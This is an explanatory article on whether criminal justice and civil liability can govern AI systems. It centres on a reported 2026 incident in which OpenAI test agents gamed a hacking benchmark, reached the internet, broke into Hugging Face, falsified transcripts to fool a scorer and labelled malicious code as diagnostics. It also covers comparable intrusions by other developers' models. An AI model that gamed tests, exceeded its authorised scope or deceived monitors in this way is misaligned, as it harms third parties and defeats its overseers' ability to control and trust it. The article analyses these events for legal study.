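# Whether criminal justice, liability and punishment can govern AI systems

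## How criminal justice and civil liability work, and the 2026 Hugging Face hack

Legal systems deal with harmful conduct mainly through criminal justice and civil liability. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes someone for breaking a rule and punishes them if they are convicted. In a civil case, someone who has been harmed asks a court to make the responsible party pay for the harm. Both institutions were developed for human beings, and courts and legislators later extended them to companies. Legal scholars began asking decades ago whether either could also govern machines.

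The question became practical as AI agents spread. These are AI systems that use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to take a series of actions toward a goal with little or no step-by-step human direction. In July 2026, agents that the American company OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had not told them to do this. A person who did the same could expect to be prosecuted under hacking laws and probably sued.

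### What the two systems do

A crime is a wrong against the public as well as its victim, so in most cases a public prosecutor brings the charge. Because the accused may face prison, a fine and a criminal record, the prosecutor must meet a high standard of proof, which in English-speaking countries is proof beyond reasonable doubt. For most serious offences, the prosecutor must prove both a guilty act and a guilty mind. The guilty act (*actus reus*) is the conduct that the statute forbids, such as taking another person's property or entering a computer system without permission. The guilty mind (*mens rea*) is the mental state that the crime requires, which may be intention, knowledge or recklessness (seeing a serious risk and taking it anyway). Someone who leaves a restaurant with a stranger's umbrella, thinking it is their own, is not guilty of theft because they lack the guilty mind. Legislators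 have dropped this requirement for some minor offences, such as speeding.

In a civil case, the injured party decides whether to sue and whether to settle. Governments can bring civil suits too. The claimant usually needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. A claimant who wins normally receives damages, a sum meant to put them in the position they would have been in without the wrong. A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. One event can lead to both a criminal and a civil case. For example, a drunk driver who injures a pedestrian may be prosecuted for the driving and sued by the pedestrian for the hospital bills.

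How much fault a claimant must prove depends on the kind of liability. In negligence, the ordinary kind, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take the care a reasonable person would have taken, and caused them harm as a result. Under strict liability, the claimant need not prove fault. The keeper of a tiger is liable for the harm it does, however secure the cage, and in many countries a manufacturer is similarly liable for injuries from a defective product. Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong. A delivery company is liable when its driver carelessly hits a cyclist on the job, even if it chose and trained the driver well. But the company is vicariously liable only if the driver committed a wrong, which requires the driver to be legally capable of committing one, as a person is.

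These rules apply to legal persons, meaning anything that can hold rights and duties in its own name. Humans are legal persons, and so are companies, which can own property, sue, and in many countries stand trial for a crime. Dogs are not legal persons, and AI systems currently aren't either, so a claimant has to find a defendant among the people and companies involved with the system.

Punishment is what most sets a criminal case apart, and its defenders have given five main justifications for it:

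- Retribution: the offender deserves a penalty, whatever its effects.
- Deterrence: the prospect of a penalty makes a violation cost the violator more than it brings.
- Incapacitation: an offender in prison, or without a driving licence, lacks the means to repeat the offence.
- Rehabilitation: treatment, education or work changes the offender's inclination to offend.
- Public condemnation: a conviction expresses the community's judgment that the conduct was wrong.

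A prison sentence can achieve one of these aims without achieving the others. For example, confining a man who will never understand why he is in prison protects the public but does nothing to reform him.

### Acting on the people behind a system, or on the system

Lawmakers could apply these tools to AI in two ways. The first is to act on the people and companies behind a system: the developer who trains it, the deployer who puts it into service, and the user who gives it tasks. This requires comparatively little new law, because the defendants are legal persons with assets and something to lose. The hard questions are who knew what, whose precautions fell short, and how to divide the damages.

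Or they could act on the system itself, by placing duties on it, finding it guilty, or imposing a sanction (a penalty or restriction for breaking a rule). It is unclear whether the defendant would then be the model, which is the trained system, or an instance, which is one running copy of it. A company can run thousands of instances of one model at the same time.

Courts already apply something like civil liability and criminal justice to dog attacks. The victim can sue the owner, and in many places a court can order the dog destroyed. The threat of a lawsuit gives owners a reason to muzzle their dogs, while the destruction order prevents that dog from attacking again. Neither requires the dog to understand the law, and nobody expects destroying one dog to deter others.

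As the example shows, a legal analogy for AI holds only if the mechanism through which the legal tool changes conduct also works for AI. Damages work because the party that pays can also take precautions and would rather do so than pay. Deterrence requires a subject that knows the rule, expects violations to be discovered, wants to avoid the penalty, and can change its behavior in response. Incapacitation requires only a barrier that holds.

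Companies show that a tool can survive a large change in its target. No court can imprison a company, but a heavy fine costs its shareholders money and may cost its managers their jobs, and those people can change what the company does. If a judge "fined" an AI system that had no use for money, only the word would have carried over. (Retribution fits this test badly, since its defenders do not rest it on any effect on conduct. What would have to carry over there is desert.)

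### The Hugging Face incident

Most of what outsiders know about the incident comes from documents released on 26 August 2026. OpenAI published a plain account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), along with a longer technical report. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Two of them are on the staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third is from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

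The three investigators' independence had limits. OpenAI set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information. The investigators had six days on its premises and about 1,300 agent transcripts to review, many of them millions of words long, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They write that they cannot rule out that the model misled them.

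The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. An agent passes a task by retrieving a hidden piece of data, the "flag", and the instructions allowed it to use only one specified weakness. OpenAI ran the tasks in sandboxes, virtual computers isolated from the outside world. It left off some of the safeguards used in its public products so that it could measure the models' full ability. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

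A claimant trying to prove that OpenAI was negligent would start with facts like the warnings it had before the attack. Since May, agents in training had been leaving each other notes on an internal server that supplied them with software, and by 26 May some had used that server to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed part of this at the time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which investigators traced to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the server down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which incidentally wiped the notes, and resumed testing on 7 July. The company also found in hindsight that training had reinforced complex forms of cheating in the research model that later drove the attack.

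On 8 July agents found a new way to reach the public internet and a new way to leave messages. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, each meant to work alone. According to Wijk and colleagues, roughly 1,200 joined the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack. Around 95 percent of the agents involved were instances of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. The agents divided up the work, and a few became coordinators. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments. Agents with little working time left agreed to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, so that the others might learn from them.

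The agents did all this to cheat on a test. Within hours they had worked out how to compute the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version did not check this. The agents could have passed by submitting the computed flags on the first day, so the rest of the operation gained them nothing.

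The two accounts differ on why the agents turned to Hugging Face. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think most hoped to learn how the scorer worked. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour classified about 60 as having that aim and about 30 as seeking solutions or other agents' attempts. The investigators did not check those labels closely. Harm to Hugging Face was not the goal in either account.

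The intrusion took about three days. On 10 July an agent found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face accounts exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. The next day agents got Hugging Face's servers to run their commands. By 13 July, according to OpenAI, the agents had run code on 41 production servers, collected credentials for internal services, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of other private data.

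Investigators could read the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked, in which agents often noted that Hugging Face was outside their assignment. One called the attack "outside intended scope" but continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another paused because it lacked permission, then treated a fellow agent's post of "GO" with a six-minute deadline as authorisation. A few declined to take part. When the board already contained many stolen credentials, one agent asked on the board for consent to email the owner of a dataset, and a second agent vetoed the email as improper manipulation of a real person.

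Wijk and colleagues found that such scruples rarely changed what agents did. They searched all the transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent even considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did so. If a human hacker had left notes like these, a prosecutor would have little trouble proving knowledge. It is much harder to determine whether the text a model generates before acting is evidence of a mental state at all.

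Because the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, they also developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. About 7 percent of the transcripts contain entries falsified this way, though all the cases the investigators found were small trials and easy to spot. Many agents also wanted to delete older entries, but as far as anyone could tell, none succeeded. In a human case, tampering with evidence suggests that the defendant knew the conduct was wrong. That inference is weaker here because the reasoning in the transcripts was about fooling an automated scorer, and the investigators saw very little about hiding from people. They did see some, as when one agent submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face and labelled it as routine diagnostics.

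Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack by autonomous agents that the company's AI-assisted monitoring had detected. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement and did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's network prompted an investigation, and on 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials when responding to the break-in.

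OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July and had shut down the research model by 25 July. The monitors it already used on much of its other work did not cover these tests. In August, OpenAI said that the monitoring system it had deployed by then would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running at the time. OpenAI made that claim with the benefit of hindsight, because during the investigation it had improved the system's ability to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. An advocacy group sued the company in September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*), and the state of California sued in November (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

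This case is easy for the law in one respect, because OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user. It trained the models, put them into service and set their tasks. In commercial use, these roles are often split among three parties.

### Disclosures by other developers

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic, a rival developer, reviewed 141,006 runs from its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of those runs its Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest intrusion was in April, and the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

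These models reached the internet without breaking out of anything, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a contractor that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open. Claude had been told there was no connection, so it mistook real companies for part of the exercise. While it believed this, its position resembled that of the diner with the wrong umbrella. The comparison is weaker for the runs where there were signs that the targets were real, which the three models handled differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing a booby-trapped software package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation and published the package, which ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.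 Anthropic warns against reading a trend into three uncontrolled cases.

In early August, Meta also disclosed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" by Irregular for letting the model onto the internet, in a statement quoted in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, again in a test that Irregular ran. According to Google's account, reproduced in Willison (2026), the model ended each intrusion after determining that the company was real.

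OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack partly to misalignment, meaning that the models acted against the aims of the people who set their tasks, and partly to missing safeguards and a slow response to early signs. Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure in how people had set up the test. Each company is describing its own conduct, and Anthropic's account is more favorable to its models. A breached company would have lost the same data either way, but a negligence suit against Anthropic would focus on whoever should have checked the internet connection, while one against OpenAI would also examine the training and the decision in June to let the run continue.

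## Whether AI is a technology or a form of intelligence

After the Hugging Face attack, people disagreed about how to describe the models' part in it. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called the intruders "rogue" agents. OpenAI held that the models had stayed focused on completing a benchmark, according to eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*. A LinkedIn user quoted in The National (2026) objected that the press was discussing rogue models instead of what OpenAI had done, and wrote that she would have expected someone to go to prison.

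Behind these reactions are two theses about how the law should see AI:

- The technology thesis: an AI system is an artefact. Its conduct belongs to the people who make and use it, and the law of products and tools is enough to deal with the harm it does.
- The agent thesis: a system that chooses means to a goal and can read a rule differs from other artefacts in a way that matters legally. Lawmakers should govern it partly as an agent that responds to rules, in addition to governing the people behind it.

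Both theses allow for holding developers liable. They disagree about whether any work remains for the law once it has dealt with the people.

### Ability, consciousness and legal status

People often treat three separate questions as one: what a system can do, whether it is conscious (has experiences, such as pain), and what rights and duties it should have in its own name. The answer to one does not determine the answers to the others. A newborn baby is conscious and has legal rights, but can do very little. A company has rights and duties without being conscious. A chess program can beat every human player, but people do not conclude from this that it should be able to own property.

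Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has high expectations of AI's abilities but strongly opposes treating it as a person. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he wrote that AI had effectively passed the Turing test and was on a path to far exceeding human performance. A few months earlier he had published an essay on "seemingly conscious AI", meaning systems that appear conscious, whether or not they are. "We must build AI for people; not to be a digital person," he wrote (quoted in Willison, 2025). He also called it dangerous to study or protect "model welfare", the possible interests of AI systems themselves. According to Jackson's *Microsoft AI CEO Warns That Treating Models as Conscious Is ‘Dangerous’* (2025), he predicted that this would feed delusions and emotional dependence and complicate existing struggles for rights.

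This argument doesn't require proof that machines lack experiences. In a newspaper version (Jamaica Gleaner, 2025), Suleyman conceded that the science is too limited to rebut claims of AI suffering easily. He argued that if a system convinces people it can suffer, some will campaign for its protection, causing social conflict whether or not the system suffers. That is a reason to build systems that don't imitate consciousness. It is weaker as evidence about what existing systems are, and Suleyman's company, which sells AI, would bear some of the cost of any protections.

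The argument also does not refute most of the agent thesis. A rule that AI agents must not enter computers without permission gives them no rights and does not depend on whether they can suffer. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the economist Shruti Rajagopalan describes AI agents as having practical agency without legal status. She argues that lawmakers should worry less about status and more about how to enforce rules when there may be no identifiable human to hold responsible.

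### The case for the technology thesis

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for viewing AI as a technology in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't imply a small effect. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They present their view as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and a recommendation to treat it as a tool that people can and should control.

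Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but have far more power because they have better knowledge and tools. By the same reasoning, a very capable AI system becomes dangerous only if it gains power. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can prevent that without first solving how to give machines the right values. Engineers can limit each system to the access its task requires, monitor what it does, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a threshold. These methods fall between having a person approve every action and trusting the model.

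If AI is a technology, responsibility for accidents falls mainly on developers and deployers, as it does with other technologies. Where the market gives them too little reason to be careful, governments can add inspections, disclosure rules and liability. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars, where Cruise deployed more aggressively than Waymo, had worse safety outcomes, lost its licence and fell behind. They believe Cruise's poor safety record helped cause its commercial failure, though they are generalising from four companies.

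Slee describes a legal counterpart to this position in *The Alignment Mistake*. Accidents involving technology almost always fall under either negligence or strict liability, and those involving self-driving cars will too. Slee objects to inventing a new category, "alignment", for generative AI. Da Silva (2022) reached a similar conclusion from philosophy in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, which criticises a proposal to allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it is designed to be moral or someone has agreed to take on the liability. Da Silva argued that requiring machines to be moral was too onerous, and that liability agreements would work only by applying norms of group responsibility that are justified independently of AI.

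The Hugging Face incident supports much of this. OpenAI could have closed the agents' route to the internet, monitored the tests and stopped the run in June without any theory of machine minds.

But the incident also counts against one of Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurances. They imagined a robot that, told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, tries to steal them. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. At OpenAI, the harm to another company happened during the testing that was supposed to catch such behaviour, and OpenAI had resumed the tests after earlier warnings. The essay also predicted that agents trained to maximise a single objective over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. OpenAI's agents, whose training had reinforced cheating, were effective enough to break into another company.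 (Narayanan and Kapoor called only *catastrophic* misalignment speculative, and this was not a catastrophe.)

Kapoor and Narayanan have since refined their position. The journalist Derek Thompson praised their original essay and accepted its account of the economy, but doubted its account of risk, partly because AI can develop dangerous abilities that its developers did not expect. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, May 2026), they noted that attackers don't have to wait for the slow organisational changes that delay AI's economic effects. They instead base their case for staying calm about misuse on resilience, such as finding and patching weaknesses in hospitals and power grids before attackers exploit them.

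In July, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, added that the framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity, for example from AI systems that improve themselves. By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, were planning to measure progress toward such self-improvement. AI has advanced rapidly on tasks where success is easy to check, and they see a growing gap between these and open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote.

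That gap is little reassurance about hacking, because hacking is one of the checkable tasks: an attacker can test whether a stolen password works. More importantly, Narayanan and Kapoor could be wrong in their forecast and right about responsibility, or the reverse. Even if AI transformed the economy in two years, its developers could still be the right people to sue.

### From goal-directed behaviour to treatment as an agent

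Some scholars describe AI systems as having goals in a purely behavioural sense. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used the term "intentional stance" for explaining something's behaviour by the goals and beliefs that would make sense of it. A person playing against a chess program takes this stance when predicting that it will protect its queen. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) applies this approach to legal intent and states that it implies nothing about consciousness. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) likewise calls AI agents a new type of actor, increasingly capable of actions that would be illegal if a human did them.

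The argument from behaviour to agent-like legal treatment has four premises:

1. Some AI agents keep to a goal and change their methods when something blocks them.
2. These agents can read a rule, and the rule can change what they do.
3. Courts infer intention from outward conduct and don't need proof of inner experience.
4. Treating such a system as an agent serves the purposes of the law better than treating it only as a tool.

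Gervais and Nay tested whether AI agents keep to their goals by asking one to build a web server with a login system, then sabotaging its work. Across 50 trials, they varied the order and severity of problems such as missing software and corrupted settings. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never substituted a different goal, and it rarely just repeated a failed command. It finished most often when all four kinds of problem occurred at once, because it abandoned the failing tools and tried something new, such as another programming language.

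This is good evidence of persistence on one kind of task, but the researchers had supplied the goal, so a defender of the technology thesis could say that the tool worked well. The Hugging Face agents went further, since nobody had asked them to attack a company. Whether they persisted, though, depends on how their goal is described. Many dropped it within hours if it was to solve the exercises by the permitted method, but they pursued it for days if it was to get a passing score.

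The philosopher John Searle argued that any purpose in a computer is derived from the people who built it. Gervais and Nay reply that the law has never required purposes to be original. In the United States, for example, a company that uses an automated purchasing program can be bound by contracts that no employee has read. This is a good reply to the view that machine goals are legally irrelevant. But it also supports the view that AI is a technology, because if a machine's purpose comes from a person, that person is an obvious defendant.

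By late 2026, there was little doubt that AI agents could read rules, though a system that can apply a rule may not follow it reliably. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack noted that they were exceeding their assignment and carried on, while Google's Gemini and one of Anthropic's models stopped. A language model can apply a rule written for people to a situation that its developers never considered, which makes it different from a lane-keeping system that engineers built to detect white lines on the road.

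The claim about intention is strongest in contract law. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case that Gervais and Nay discuss, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale, whatever he had privately intended, because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious.

In criminal law, a defendant's actual state of mind often matters. Gervais and Nay cite *Morissette v. United States* (1952) to show that juries usually infer intent from circumstances. But the defendant in that case had taken old bomb casings from a government firing range, believing they had been abandoned, and the Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the trial judge had not let the jury consider that belief. His conduct was evidence of his state of mind but could not replace it. Courts that convict companies rely less on individual psychology,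 but they still start from what employees knew or intended. When an AI agent does something that no employee foresaw, there may be no such knowledge or intent to use.

Opponents of the last premise fear that a machine defendant would distract from the people responsible, as the LinkedIn user complained. Gervais and Nay largely share that concern. They separate legal status from attribution, which means deciding whose act something is. They want courts to treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular purposes and then attribute it to the people or companies the system acts for, so that humans still answer for it.

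A stronger version of the agent thesis needs cases where a rule for the system prevents harm that rules for people would not. There are plausible candidates, such as when an agent found credentials for Hugging Face accounts. No human was watching, so only the agents could apply a rule against using them. A defender of the technology thesis can accept this and give the developer a duty to build agents that refuse. Under both theses, the machine should then behave the same way, but the theses differ over whether the machine itself has a legal duty.

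### Positions that reject the choice

The Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin use ideas from both sides. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they compare AI programs to agents acting on behalf of people, but insist that only humans have a real stake in a case. They want to address a problem with legal rules that depend on what someone intended. If AI programs have no intentions, a company might escape liability under these rules by having a program do what an employee used to do.

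Suppose a chatbot invents crimes and attributes them to a politician. In the United States, a public figure suing for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. It makes no sense to ask this about a program with no intentions. Ayres and Balkin would ask instead whether the designers took reasonable care in choosing training data, testing the model and filtering its output. If a user deliberately prompted the chatbot for defamatory material and published it, Ayres and Balkin would apply the ordinary rules to the user, because the user has intentions.

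They propose two methods already familiar in law. A court can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it can ignore intention and measure conduct against an external standard such as reasonable care. The standard should be at least as high as it would be for a human doing the same job. For example, the law demands the highest level of care from a human adviser who manages a client's money, so a firm that uses AI to do this would owe the same level of care.

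Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers people's mental states mainly to protect human liberty. If speakers could be punished for honest mistakes, they might stay silent about important matters. A program has no liberty to protect and doesn't become afraid to speak. This argument is persuasive about the program, but less so about the people who develop and use it. A developer facing liability for false statements may make its chatbot refuse to discuss politicians at all, and users would lose accurate information along with the errors. Ayres and Balkin acknowledge that listeners have rights, but do not think those rights justify applying a test of intention to a program that has no intentions.

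Their claim that AI lacks human-like intentions also covers only the systems of 2024. Since then, agents have become much better at long tasks. But the proposal doesn't depend on AI lacking intentions, because an objective standard applies whether or not a system has them.

Jason Allen and Florian Gamper, legal scholars at Singapore Management University, reject both legal personality for AI and the idea that AI systems are "mere tools". Their framework has four parts, defined here in their usual senses: artifactuality (someone made the system), affordance (what it enables people to do), agentivity (how far it behaves like an agent) and attribution (who is responsible for the result). According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026), liability must ultimately fall on a human or an existing legal person, such as a company.

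Allen and Gamper then use a matrix to decide what kind of liability applies, based on how transparent, closely supervised and predictable the system is. The legal responses range from ordinary fault-based liability through strict liability to outright prohibition. The machine's autonomy therefore affects the legal response without making the machine a defendant. If a system is too opaque for a victim to prove what went wrong, for instance, that is a reason to drop the requirement to prove fault.

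In *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*, an interview introduced by Sahay (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell treats AI as a social technology like a market or a bureaucracy, which produces a simplified representation of a complex society, rather than as a tool or a mind. Markets can cause harm that nobody intended, and regulators respond with rules for the participants. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading may have played a part, they introduced new limits on trading, such as circuit breakers. The comparison suits a model that condenses the writing of millions of people, but is less useful for deciding what to do when a single AI agent uses a stolen password.

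### A brake controller, a dog, an employee and an AI agent

The two theses are easier to judge against specific cases. The answers below simplify rules that vary between countries.

| Case | What a court asks | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| A software fault in a car's brake controller causes a crash | Was the product defective, for example because a safer design was feasible? | The manufacturer, and possibly a supplier or garage |
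| A dog bites a visitor | Who kept the dog? In some places, did the keeper know it was dangerous? | The keeper |
| A bank clerk steals from a customer | What did the clerk intend? Was the theft closely connected with the job? Did the bank supervise the clerk properly? | The clerk, and often the bank in a civil case |
| An AI agent breaks into a company's computers | Did any person intend the break-in or knowingly risk it? Did the developer, deployer and user take reasonable care? | Only those people and companies |

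The technology thesis fits the brake controller well. Intent is irrelevant, and engineers can usually compare the faulty design with a better one. That comparison is harder for an AI agent, because its behaviour can vary from one run to the next. For example, only a small fraction of OpenAI's agents joined the attack. A claimant might struggle to identify a defect in the model but could more easily point to the missing safeguards around it.

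Animals are less predictable than brakes, and the law has long dealt with that by looking to their keepers. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard have developed a "canine" framework for AI, which Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes. Drawing on medieval English animal law, they sort systems by how risky they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them:

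- "Pomeranians" are low-risk systems with a clear owner, such as New York City's chatbot for businesses, which told employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips.
- "Pit bulls" are risky but also have an owner. A system that ranks emergency patients is one example, and it needs closer regulation.
- "Foxes" are low-risk systems without a clear owner, such as a freely available model that thousands of developers have copied and modified.
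- "Wolves" are dangerous systems outside anyone's control.

Farrar describes the Hugging Face attack as a version of the wolf scenario. By the framework's own criteria, it was closer to a pit bull escaping from its yard, because OpenAI owned the models, had chosen to run them, and could shut them down. The distinction matters because people harmed by a wolf have no owner to sue.

A court can take account of a dangerous disposition in a dog or an AI agent without asking whether either is guilty. Unlike a dog, however, the agents could read their instructions, and some experimented with concealment, which makes them more like a dishonest clerk.

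The clerk, however, is a separate defendant who can go to prison and may have money to repay the victim. The clerk has also committed a wrong for which the bank can be vicariously liable. An AI agent is not a separate defendant, and it has not committed a wrong for which the company can be vicariously liable. Ayres and Balkin's approach would solve the second problem by letting a court hold the company liable when the agent's conduct falls below an objective standard, much as if an employee had done the same thing.

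Under the technology thesis, the victim in the Hugging Face case can already sue OpenAI. Evidence about the agents' abilities still matters because it helps show what the company could have done. If agents could recognise that a target was out of bounds, and some stopped, the victim can argue that it was feasible for OpenAI to train more of them to stop.

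## Who is guilty when an AI system does what would be a crime

A claimant can win a civil case against OpenAI by proving that the company was careless, but to convict someone of hacking, a prosecutor usually has to prove that they meant to enter the computer. It is unclear who, if anyone, meant to enter Hugging Face's computers. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a thought experiment from Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University who testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. Ohm said that if you took any of the long reports on the incident and replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee", it "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

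The substitution shows how much a prosecutor could prove about the conduct. But it also adds an employee, a legal person who can have a guilty mind and whose crimes on the job can make the employer guilty too. The real case has no such employee, so the prosecutor has to look for guilt in the AI system itself, in an individual behind it, or in the company.

### Hallevy's three models

The Israeli legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy set out the main options in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), long before AI agents existed in their present form. The paper proposed three models: perpetration via another, natural-probable-consequence liability and direct liability. These models lead to different results in the Hugging Face case.

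Perpetration via another treats the AI system as an innocent instrument. If a woman sends a six-year-old into a shop to bring out a watch, the child is not guilty of theft, but she is, just as if she had taken it herself. In the same way, a criminal who tells an AI agent to break into Hugging Face is guilty of hacking. This model doesn't reach OpenAI's staff, because none of them gave that instruction. As the software developer Laurie Voss points out, an owner who orders a dog to attack supplies the intent that the dog lacks, so the rule is no use against an owner who had no such intent. (Voss (2026), in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, goes through the legal theories one at a time, as a self-described non-lawyer.)

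Natural-probable-consequence liability covers people who did not intend the crime but should have foreseen it. Courts developed the rule for accomplices. The lookout in a burglary, for example, may be guilty of another burglar's assault on the householder if violence was a likely result of the plan. For OpenAI, the issue would be whether a break-in was a likely result of giving hacking tasks, many of them impossible, to agents with reduced safeguards.

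There is some evidence that it was. OpenAI staff co-wrote the ExploitGym paper, which was published two months before the attack. Voss notes that in the paper's tests an earlier model, GPT-5.5, captured 210 flags, but 90 of them did not count because the model had used a different weakness from the one assigned. This shows that agents would break the rules of the exercise, but it is weaker evidence that they would leave the exercise and attack a company. OpenAI's experience in May and June is more damaging, because by then its agents had already reached the internet without permission.

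There is also a legal obstacle, because the lookout had joined one crime before becoming guilty of another, whereas testing a model's hacking ability is lawful. Extending the rule to lawful work would convict people of an intentional crime for being careless. Several American states have narrowed or abandoned the rule even for human accomplices, partly because it can punish people as murderers when they never meant to kill.

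Under direct liability, an AI system is guilty if it commits the prohibited act with the required mental state. The agents' acts are well documented, and a prosecutor could offer their written reasoning as evidence of intent. But the federal hacking statute applies to "whoever" commits the offence, and US law defines that word to include individuals and companies. An AI system is neither, so the case would end before the court considered its mental state.

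The closest case Voss found to a prosecution of a machine involved the Random Darknet Shopper, a bot that a Swiss art collective gave $100 a week in bitcoin to buy random items from illegal online markets. In 2015 it bought ten ecstasy pills. The police seized the bot, held it for three months and returned everything except the drugs, without charging anyone. They treated the bot as property, as they might a van used in a robbery. Legislators could change the law to allow a machine to be tried, but the legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch built the best case they could for punishing AI and still concluded that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits.

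### The responsibility gap

If the system can't be guilty, the people behind it are the obvious alternative. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn would sometimes leave nobody to blame, and he called this a responsibility gap. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, summarises the argument, which has four steps:

1. A manufacturer is normally responsible for a machine's errors because it controls how the machine works.
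2. A learning machine can act in ways that its manufacturer could not foresee or control.
3. It is unjust to hold people responsible for something they could not foresee or control.
4. Society must therefore either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

Krook extends this to AI agents. The user can't predict the agent's behaviour any better than the developer can. And when many people and programs each contribute a little to the outcome, it is hard to blame any one of them.

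The usual reply is that the prosecutor can look at earlier conduct. A driver who has a seizure cannot control the car when it hits someone, but if the driver knew that seizures were likely, the decision to drive was reckless. Similarly, a developer who could not have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face specifically might have known that its agents could escape and attack somebody. This reply rejects the third step as it applies to specific events, because it is enough that the person could foresee the kind of harm and take precautions.

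Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, gives three American cases that test the limits of this. In one of them, Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs that had been involved in about 30 incidents of threatening or uncontrolled behaviour. She ignored advice to muzzle them, and they killed a neighbour. A jury convicted her of murder. The California Supreme Court held that the charge required her to have been aware that she was endangering someone's life, though she did not need to want anyone dead.

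Prosecutors have had less success against companies. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a fire in a Ford Pinto, alleging that executives knew the fuel tank was dangerous and chose to save money. The jury acquitted Ford. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the backup driver, who had been watching a video. According to Voss, the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation, although investigators had found that Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking.

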